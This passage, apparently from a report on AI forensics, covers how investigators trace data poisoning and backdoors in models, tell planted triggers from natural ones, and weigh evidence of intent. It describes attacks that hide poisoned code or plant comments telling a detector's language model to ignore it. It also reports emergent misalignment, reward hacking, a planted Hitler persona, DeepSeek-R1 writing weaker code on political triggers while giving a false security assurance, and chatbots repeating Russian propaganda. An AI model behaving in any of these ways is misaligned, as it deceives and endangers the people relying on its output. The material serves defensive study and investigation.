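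2. A program converts this code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for each function in each training file, and keeps the 500 files with the closest match.
3. The language model reads each of these files and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Comparing individual functions makes it harder to hide a short piece of bad code in a long file. Comparing code by meaning also helps when an attacker has renamed or disguised it.

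The researchers fine-tuned code models on 80,000 clean Python files and a few poisoned ones. They used eight types of attack to plant three kinds of flaw, such as a disabled check that a website is genuine. Most attacks used 20 poisoned files, but one needed 140. The table compares the results with those for *Poison Forensics*, which Gao and colleagues also tried on this task. They didn't publish precision for either method, so the precision figures for code are calculated from their error counts.

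| Method | Tested on | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics (Shan and colleagues) | Image and malware classifiers | Over 96.8% | Over 98.4% |
| Poison Forensics (retested by Gao and colleagues) | Code models | 11–83% | About 1–16% |
| CodeTracer, 20 poisoned files | Code models | 97–100% | About 22–44% |
| CodeTracer, 140 poisoned files | Code models | 97–98% | About 72–83% |

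Gao and colleagues blame the poor retest results on the design of the poisoned code, which is meant to look harmless and so doesn't form a separate cluster. They were testing a competitor to their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

CodeTracer wrongly flagged only 25 to 72 of the 80,000 clean files in each test, but with only 20 poisoned files to find, most of the files it flagged were clean. A programmer could read several dozen files in a day or two, so the method is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the people who wrote the flagged files.

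A CodeTracer search took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 on average. CodeTracer still found at least 95% of the poisoned files when attackers who knew how it worked padded the bad code with irrelevant lines or added comments telling the language model to ignore that code. But Gao and colleagues assume that users report unsafe completions honestly. An attacker could submit a false report to implicate someone else's files, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports.

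The method works when the harmful output resembles the poison, so it would probably fail on the *Winter Soldier* samples or on the lists of numbers that passed on a fondness for cats. Influence functions might do better in these cases because they compare effects on the weights instead of comparing text. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Sindlinger and colleagues tested this.

### Comparing model files

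If someone tampered with the weights directly, searching the training data will not reveal the cause. Investigators can instead subtract the weights of a trusted copy from those of the suspect file. A rank-one edit like the one behind the false Moon-landing claim would change only one matrix. Investigators could restore the original matrix and check whether the false answer disappears, which takes minutes and requires no retraining.

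Fine-tuning normally makes small changes across much of the model. If an attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned data before uploading it, comparing it with the original would show that the file had changed but not which changes caused the harm. Investigators could still restore one layer at a time to narrow down the cause, although this might not work if the behaviour depends on many layers together.

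### What each party can establish

Few investigators have access to everything these methods need. In the financial-assistant example, Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe how the model's provider, the advice firm and a regulator investigate the same incident.

| Party | What it can examine | What it concludes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider ("white-box" access) | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Poisoned fine-tuning examples caused the steering | High |
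| Advice firm ("grey-box") | Logs, prompts, client histories, the document store and records of the assistant's actions | The suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the steering, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator ("black-box") | Reported outputs, version names and whatever the others share | The harm is systematic, but could come from the weights or the inputs | Low |

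The regulator has to study a substitute model that imitates the assistant, and later learns that the provider has already updated the original. The regulator therefore can't check whether the model now in service is the one that caused the harm. In its incident report, the firm combines its own findings with the provider's and gives a separate confidence level for each.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose these levels of confidence for an invented case, so the levels illustrate the effect of access but don't measure it. They also warn that tracing methods are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. Given the mixed results for influence functions, the provider's conclusion would deserve high confidence only if the steering stopped after the provider removed the suspect examples and retrained the model. An outside expert would also need to see that test, because the provider has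 an interest in the result and might, for example, prefer to blame the firm's document store.

The party that first suffers the harm often cannot get the evidence that best explains it. Training data lasts and can be the most useful evidence in a poisoning case, but it usually stays with the developer. The harmed party can more easily examine the model's inputs, but these disappear quickly unless it has logged them.

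### Which records must exist beforehand

Investigators can't recreate most of this evidence after the event. The table lists the main records they would need.

| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Hash of each version of a dataset | Check that the data under examination is the data the model trained on |
| Source of each example and a log of edits | Link poisoned examples to a supplier or account |
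| Checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training | Find out when the behaviour appeared |
| Training settings, random seeds and order of the data | Retrain under the same conditions |
| Complete inputs, including retrieved documents | Replay the harmful output |
| Dated copies of the document store | Test whether a planted page caused the output |
| Model version behind each output | Examine the right model |

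If a developer saved checkpoints during training and the behaviour persisted once learned, an investigator could find where it first appeared by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating. With 64 checkpoints, this would take about six tests. At least some of the poison must be in the data the model had seen by the time the behaviour appeared.

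In federated learning, the coordinator has no training examples to search, so it has to look for the device or institution that sent a malicious update. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding these participants. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically depend on gradient information stored during training.

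A version name alone is weak evidence of what produced an output, because a provider can change a model's settings or the system around it without changing the name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, timestamped record that links each output to the exact model, configuration and documents that produced it, a capability they describe as missing. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, which should make logs more common, but it doesn't define such a record.

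Ordinary business records can be just as useful. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) groups the traces that an AI system leaves during its life into seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a larger system, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order, because developers often repeat or skip them, and evidence of a crime at one stage may turn up at another. For instance, if a supplier sold poisoned data, the buyer may have payment records and emails about the price, while an old audit may show when the model still behaved normally.

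Staeves and colleagues also assess which questions investigators can answer with current forensic techniques.

| Question | Current techniques |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Sufficient |
| When did the abnormal behaviour first appear? | Sufficient |
| Did someone replace the model during deployment? | Sufficient |
| Did someone alter the data during preparation? | Need adapting, because there is too much data to read |
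| What effect did the data have on the model? | Inadequate |

They advise investigators to start with documents, audits and version histories, and often to examine the model itself last. This advice is more pessimistic about tracing than the financial-assistant example, in which the provider traces the behaviour to its training data with high confidence. The experimental results fall between these positions. Tracing can work well on particular tasks with complete data, but nobody has shown that it works reliably on the full training data of a large chatbot.

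Staeves and colleagues applied their model to only one case, the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian. They matched 30 pieces of evidence to the model's stages. Of these, 26 came from governance and quality assurance, including rules on drivers' shifts and phone use, and four came from the car's use. None came from data acquisition, data preparation or model development, the stages where data poisoning happens.

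### Repair after discovery

Tracing the poison doesn't remove its effect from the weights, so the developer still has to train a new model, repair the old one or withdraw it.

How long retraining takes depends mainly on where the poison entered. The bank could retrain its small loan model in minutes. A developer with poisoned fine-tuning data can go back to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat only the later stages. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the developer may have to repeat nearly everything, which would take months for a model like Llama 2.

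An earlier checkpoint helps only a little when the poison is spread evenly through the data. If there were 250 poisoned documents, a checkpoint from 10% of the way through training would already have been trained on about 25 of them, and restarting from it would save only 10% of the computing. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant their backdoor, so a developer might risk using a checkpoint from 30% of the way through, after about 75 poisoned documents. But they measured that threshold for one simple behaviour, and a different backdoor might need fewer documents.

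For the same reason, a developer may not have to find every poisoned document. If a search missed 3% of 250, only seven or eight would remain. If it missed half, 125 would remain, which is between the number that failed in those experiments and the number that worked. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the attacks succeeded 17–89% of the time before the search and no more than 3% of the time after the files flagged by CodeTracer were removed. The clean files removed by mistake matter little here, since only 72 of 80,000 were lost.

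Unlearning adjusts a model's weights to cancel the effect of particular data without full retraining. The influence formula is one way to calculate the adjustment. In the loan example, it would remove most of the damage, but the model would still slightly overstate the district's risk. In large neural networks, where the formula's assumptions fail, the remaining error is harder to predict.

Confirming that a repair has worked is also difficult. An investigator who knows the trigger can at least test it thousands of times. But a backdoor may stop responding only temporarily, as in the pirate-talk experiment, and a corrected fact may still lead to poor decisions, as in the capitals game. A test of the original output could pass in both cases.

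A company that runs its model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, but a company that has published the file can't recall it from people who have downloaded it. Some of them may have fine-tuned or compressed their copies, which would then no longer match the hash in a public warning. Replacing the model also doesn't fix newer models trained on its answers, or deal with poisoned pages in web archives unless the developer shares a list of them.

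Repairing the model also does not undo its past decisions. If the bank received 200 applications a year from the poisoned district, it would have to review about 400 from the two years before anyone noticed. It could do this only if it had kept the applications and knew which version of the model had assessed each one.

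## How can a deliberate attack be told from an ordinary error?

Once the bank finds the 40 false loan records, it knows what to remove from its file, but to blame the contractor it has to establish four separate claims.

| Claim | In the loan case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | It refuses sound applicants from one district | Decisions on similar applicants elsewhere |
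| Particular data or weights caused this | 40 repaid loans appear as defaults | The ledgers, and a model retrained without those records |
| Someone put them there on purpose | The changes were not a clerical slip | Edit logs, messages, payments |
| A named party did it | The contractor made the changes | Who controlled the account and the computer |

Strong evidence for one claim may not support the others. Retraining can show that the 40 records caused the refusals, but the result would be the same if a clerk had added them by mistake during an import. A log may prove that somebody altered a file on purpose, even if the change never affected the model.

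According to Staeves and colleagues, investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether a property was deliberate. Developers still choose training settings largely by trial and error, so nobody can reliably infer intent from those choices.

### Patterns that nobody intended

A bad import, a factory closure, past unfairness or drift could innocently explain the bank's refusals. Language models can also learn chance correlations, because developers assemble fine-tuning data from many datasets made for different purposes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chunky Post-Training*. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and the right answer was 13.

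The researchers traced similar faults in Tülu 3, an open model, to its training data, which its developers publish in full. About 250 examples showed the model rejecting false premises about inventions, such as in a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. False denials became rarer when the researchers removed these examples or added questions about real inventors.

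In another case, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had requested. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses were in one set of coding exercises. To an investigator who didn't know the data's history, this would look much like a backdoor planted by a supplier, because unusual wording triggers an odd behaviour and most of the examples come from one source.

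Surviving later training is not a sign that a pattern was planted deliberately, because accidental patterns can survive it too. For example, maths questions written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, led Tülu 3 to invent the output of a programming tool it couldn't use, and this continued after reinforcement learning on maths.

### Planted triggers and natural features

Suppose 300 pictures in a training set show a cat in a hat. An attacker may have pasted in the hats, or the pictures may come from a website for people who dress up their cats. If the pictures are identical in both cases, a program that examines only the dataset has to give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one.

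In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) carried out this attack by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained classifier more likely to classify them as cats. They also showed that an attacker may not need to plant anything, because adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on unaltered data label it "tennis ball".

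"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) concludes that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, which an attacker may be able to violate.

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look unusual in the model's internal activity | The attacker designs them to look normal there |
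| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the picture | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | The attacker keeps the labels correct |
| Natural patterns that appear in more examples than an attacker can plant are enough for good accuracy | Accuracy also depends on rare patterns |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be how strongly a model favours the recorded label, on average, for examples with a given feature after training on k such examples. The strength of the feature is

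s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more example. To estimate it, they trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each experiment, mostly on random halves of the same data. They then deleted the examples that their method scored highest and trained a new model on the rest.

In one test, 1.5% of the examples were poisoned, and the resulting model classified only 19.9% of triggered pictures correctly. After the deletion, that figure rose to 85.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

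The method makes a model safer but gives little evidence of a deliberate attack. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the method would find something to delete there too. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this, because a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make an even better trigger. To establish intent, an investigator needs information from outside the dataset, such as the original photographs or the bank's ledgers.

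### Backdoors in models that nobody attacked

Natural weaknesses of this kind are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the internet, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one model that judges whether a text is favourable, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of film reviews in two test sets.

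Natural triggers can also be smaller than planted ones. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made an ordinary image classifier give the same wrong answer for 93.8% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In a poisoned model that Tao and colleagues used for comparison, the planted patch measured about 48 by 48 pixels. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. They had to search for these triggers with access to the models, so most users would probably never encounter them by chance.

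A scanner's alarm may therefore show that somebody could exploit a model without showing that anybody planted the weakness. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes natural backdoors in models that process computer code as well. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, met the same problem in its multi-year programme on detecting backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass, and write that such "natural Trojans" blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one.

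Looking inside the model may not settle the question either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the *Gaperon* models, in which Latin phrases switch the output to French or German. It compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The overlap implies that three to six heads were in both groups. For this kind of backdoor at least, the planted behaviour largely reuses the model's ordinary parts, so an investigator probably won't find a separate mechanism that looks out of place.

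### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can produce something very like a backdoor. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied what happens when only some of the training examples are bad, as would usually be the case in practice.

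They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as text in a Python program. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people.

| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
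|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment appeared in the Python format even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced GPT-4o's misalignment rate in that format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

The researchers chose the insecure code on purpose, but a developer who gathers code from public sites could easily collect some by accident. The resulting model could pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a particular format appears, just as a backdoored model would. A trigger that resembles the bad training data suggests an accident, because an attacker can choose any trigger. But an attacker who knew about emergent misalignment could also supply insecure code, so the resemblance doesn't rule out an attack.

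Misbehaviour also does not always increase with the amount of bad data. On some questions, it peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. An investigator who added more suspect data to test whether it was the cause might see less misbehaviour and wrongly rule the data out.

Models can also become misaligned through reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a training program scores their work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models began to reward hack, but not in models that never learned to. If the bad behaviour comes from the model's own attempts during training, a search of the data that people supplied may not find the cause.

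### Signs that bear on intent

A narrow trigger that no user would type by chance, such as a string of random characters, suggests that someone planted it deliberately, but not necessarily to cause harm. Staeves and colleagues note that some companies mark their models by making them memorise an abnormal data point, and Inria planted its triggers for research. Developers can also create a trigger while trying to prevent misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that planted a Hitler persona, together with an instruction meant to explain the odd answers away. Without the instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but with it they did so almost every time. A careful attacker can also use ordinary words or imitate a common labelling mistake, so the absence of an odd trigger is only weak evidence against an attack.

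Changes clustered in time or source may indicate that one person made them. In the loan case, random errors across the whole file would almost never all fall in a district that supplies 0.4% of the records, but a fault in importing that district's spreadsheet would put them all there within seconds. An attacker can also avoid clustering by spreading the changes over several months and accounts. The direction of the changes is also weak evidence of an attack. All 40 false records showed a repaid loan as a default, but a fault that reversed 40 of the district's 400 outcomes at random would still have roughly a one in nine chance of missing all 20 real defaults.

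Tampered logs are stronger evidence, because a faulty import doesn't delete its own record. But a clerk might delete an entry to hide a mistake, and routine settings may erase old logs. An attacker with administrator access could also forge entries that implicate a colleague. Copies held elsewhere help investigators rule people out. If the file the contractor delivered already contains the false outcomes, nobody at the bank introduced them after delivery. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators hash static evidence such as datasets when they collect it and record everyone who handles it afterwards.

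Almost any fault benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary is weak evidence of an attack. Rival lenders might gain from the bank's refusals without having caused them. The contractor acted from a grudge and gained no money, so an investigator who followed only payments would miss the culprit. Someone who wanted to damage a rival could also choose a target that made the rival look guilty.

Independent intelligence, such as an informant's account or messages planning the attack, can be direct evidence of intent, but outsiders often can't check it. An informant may have a grudge, and two agencies that reach the same conclusion may both rely on one source. A government may also refuse to reveal how it obtained the messages, which would make them hard to use in court.

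Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to consider that a model may behave harmfully without having been attacked. They also warn that randomness in a model's output can give an attacker plausible deniability.

### Estimating the probability of an attack

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 1,000 faults like the bank's comes from an attack, and that the pattern of changes in the file appears in 50% of attacks and 1% of errors, making it 50 times as likely in an attack. Of 100,000 faults, 100 would be attacks and 99,900 would be errors. The pattern would appear in 50 of the attacks and 999 of the errors, so a fault with the pattern would have a 50/1,049, or about 5%, chance of being an attack.

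The bank then finds independent evidence of where the false records came from. A backup at the contractor's hosting company shows that somebody entered the false outcomes by hand, one at a time, with the correct ledger open. Suppose such evidence appears in 80% of attacks and 0.8% of errors, making it 100 times more likely in an attack than in an error. That leaves 40 of the 50 attacks and about 8 of the 999 errors, so the probability of an attack rises to 40/48, or about 83%.

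The general rule is that

odds after = odds before × 50 × 100.

Here the odds move from 999 to 1 against an attack to about 5 to 1 in favour. This result depends heavily on the starting figure, called the prior.

| Share of such faults that are attacks | Probability after the pattern | Probability after the provenance evidence as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8% | 83% |
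| 1 in 100 | 34% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 99.8% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because the public record omits undiscovered attacks and probably many ordinary faults. A known grudge may justify a higher prior probability of an attack, but the bank must not count the grudge again as evidence.

The factor of 50 also depends on how often the sign appears in innocent cases. Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors, which arise without an attack, in every model they searched, so finding an exploitable trigger would have a factor close to 1 and barely change the probability of an attack.

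Multiplying the factors is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both given an attack and given an error. Suppose one of the contractor's staff had the correct ledger open but copied from the wrong column. That mistake could explain both the pattern and the record of manual changes. If the provenance evidence is only 5 times as likely under an attack as under an error once the pattern is known, the odds of an attack become 250 to 999, and the probability is 20%, not 83%. If the backup adds no information beyond the pattern, the probability stays at about 5%.

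The 83% is also only the probability that somebody attacked the bank. If several people knew the contractor's password, and the bank thinks there is an 80% chance that the contractor was using the account, the probability that the contractor was the attacker is 0.83 × 0.8, or about two-thirds.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

If the bank mistakes an attack for an error, the contractor keeps access to the bank's data and may have planted poison that the bank hasn't found. Retraining on new records from the same contractor could bring the refusals back. If the bank mistakes an error for an attack, an innocent contractor could lose their livelihood, and the faulty import that caused the problem would go on corrupting records. A false accusation between states might lead to retaliation, which a third country could want.

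How much evidence the bank needs depends on what it plans to do. Let F be the cost of an action if the contractor is innocent, and M the cost of not taking it if the contractor is guilty. If p is the probability of guilt, acting is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that

p > F / (F + M).

The table applies this rule to three actions with invented costs.

| Action | F | M | Probability needed |
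|---|---|---|---|
| Set the contractor's data aside and preserve all logs | €20,000 | €1,000,000 | 2% |
| End the contract | €200,000 | €400,000 | 33% |
| Accuse the contractor publicly | €2,000,000 | €100,000 | 95% |

Given these figures, the bank should set the data aside based on the pattern alone. At 67% it could also end the contract, but it should not make a public accusation. Much of the harm from a mistake would fall on the contractor, so a bank that counted only its own losses would set F too low and accuse too readily.

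### What the law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a company doesn't have to prove an attack before taking action. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pre-trained components.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Refusing loans to one district might qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and generally within 15 days of learning of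 the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases. So the bank could not delay its report until it had decided whether to blame the contractor.

Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A bank that retrained its model immediately without keeping a copy could destroy the evidence.

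Dehghantanha and Homayoun list duties to record events automatically, keep technical documentation and retain logs. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses somebody else's system must inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident. Logs must generally be kept for at least six months, which would be too short for a case like the bank's, which nobody noticed for two years, although financial regulation may require banks to keep records for longer.

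Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

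Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind leading chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required their providers to maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

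## What do the known and suspected cases show?

In five episodes between 2016 and 2026, somebody interfered with a model's training, tried to, or was suspected of it. None closely resembles the loan example, which has a false file, two years of refusals and a culprit. Each real case lacks some part of this. Either a model misbehaves and nobody knows why, or a group wants to influence models but nobody can show that its text changed any weights.

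### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable language model with 671 billion weights. The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether R1 wrote worse code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

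The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and put an instruction before each one. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which was irrelevant to the task. With 121 versions of the instruction and five attempts at each combination, each model received 121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts. The researchers ran the downloaded model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. A second language model graded the security of the code.

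R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the plain instruction and in 27.2% when the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always carried out such requests. Before some of these refusals, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task.

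The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than the total of 30,250 prompts might suggest, because each version of the instruction produced only 250 answers. The 27.2% rate represents 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 for the plain version. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, or in about four of the 120 comparisons with the plain version. The stronger evidence is that several related subjects had the same effect.

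Grading errors are unlikely to explain the gap. The grader agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers, and random errors would tend to narrow the gap. Grading errors could create a false gap only if the grader judged politically sensitive code more harshly than other code.

CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site with sign-up and administration pages, but omitted the checks that should have kept strangers out of them. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws. In another test, R1 generated insecure payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, and its output included an assurance that the code followed PayPal's best practices, so a customer who relied on that assurance would have had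 no warning.

News of the findings appeared about eight months after R1's release. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry dated 17 September in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, refers to nearly twice as many flaws in code for some groups. CrowdStrike's own account in November gives an increase of up to 50%. The tests document flawed code, but not a break-in at any organisation that used it.

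CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment. The refusals may well be deliberate, since they fit the same rules. The same words may therefore trigger both an intended behaviour and an accidental one in R1.

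DeepSeek could look for the cause by searching its fine-tuning data. Outsiders can do less, but they can test the pre-trained model from which DeepSeek made R1, because DeepSeek published it too. If political words already worsen that model's code, the cause probably lies in its pre-training text; if not, it probably lies in later training. CrowdStrike found much the same bias, often more extreme, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers, so a customer who avoided R1 might still encounter the problem. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat CrowdStrike's tests, but there seems to be no published replication and no reply from DeepSeek.

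### The Pravda network in chatbots' search results

The Pravda network republishes pro-Russian material in dozens of languages on sites that look like news outlets. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model trained on many European languages, the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) adds that the network collects its stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own.

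A chatbot can pick up these stories through retrieval or through training. Most published tests use chatbots that search the web, so they provide little evidence about whether the models learned the stories in training.

In the best-known test, NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sources, checked how ten leading chatbots handled 15 false stories from a Moscow-based network (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

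*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four copies of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. How often the chatbots cited Pravda sites depended on the kind of question.

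| Kind of question | Example | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad claims that the press has widely debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Narrow claims found only in pro-Kremlin sources | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian missile? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if Russia had successfully manipulated the chatbots, references to Pravda would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

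But the two explanations overlap. A planted claim, like a rare trigger, has the most effect where little other text contradicts it, and a search tool returns planted pages when nobody else has covered the subject. A campaign that floods the web with every available pro-Russian story will therefore succeed mainly with the obscure ones, whether or not it targeted them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they think a network doing so would focus more on niche stories than Pravda does.

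The individual chatbots' results also show that citing the network is different from repeating falsehoods. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda, so an investigator would have no link to show that the network caused those errors. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations, and most of those answers questioned the claim.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with ones they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately. The other two could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. The samples also differ, since at most four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were in both studies, and Alyukov and colleagues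 used only five questions from the earlier audit.

Tests in 2026 produced an equally wide range of results. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit organisation, chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press hardly covers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) reports 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of two models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. These rates do not apply to ordinary questions about the war, because GDI selected questions that lacked reliable coverage.

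The answers also varied from one attempt to the next. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral sometimes said there was no evidence, sometimes attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes stated it as fact. Asking the question only once could therefore have led to very different conclusions about the model.

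Other audits used different questions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study in which the British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian outfit, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six answers supported the claims and 52% refuted them. The German broadcaster NDR found citations of the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Counting citations can miss some of the influence, however. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing what it used, so GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

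Blocking the sites may be less effective than it sounds. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which its search returned a listed site fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet Claude still agreed with the claims about as often, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. The sample is too small to show whether blocking made a difference, but the claims may also have reached Claude through sites not on the list.

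The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that chatbots give at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month in the European Union. The group multiplied estimates of how many people use chatbots for news, how much of that use concerns Ukraine and how many questions people ask per visit, then took 18% of the result.

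The 18% comes from research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on how chatbots surface Russian state media, described in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). An answer can draw on state media without being false, so the total measures contact with Russian sources more than belief in their claims. It also implies about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. If only 5% of them supported a false claim, as in the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, that would be about 140,000 answers a month.

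### The Pravda network in training data

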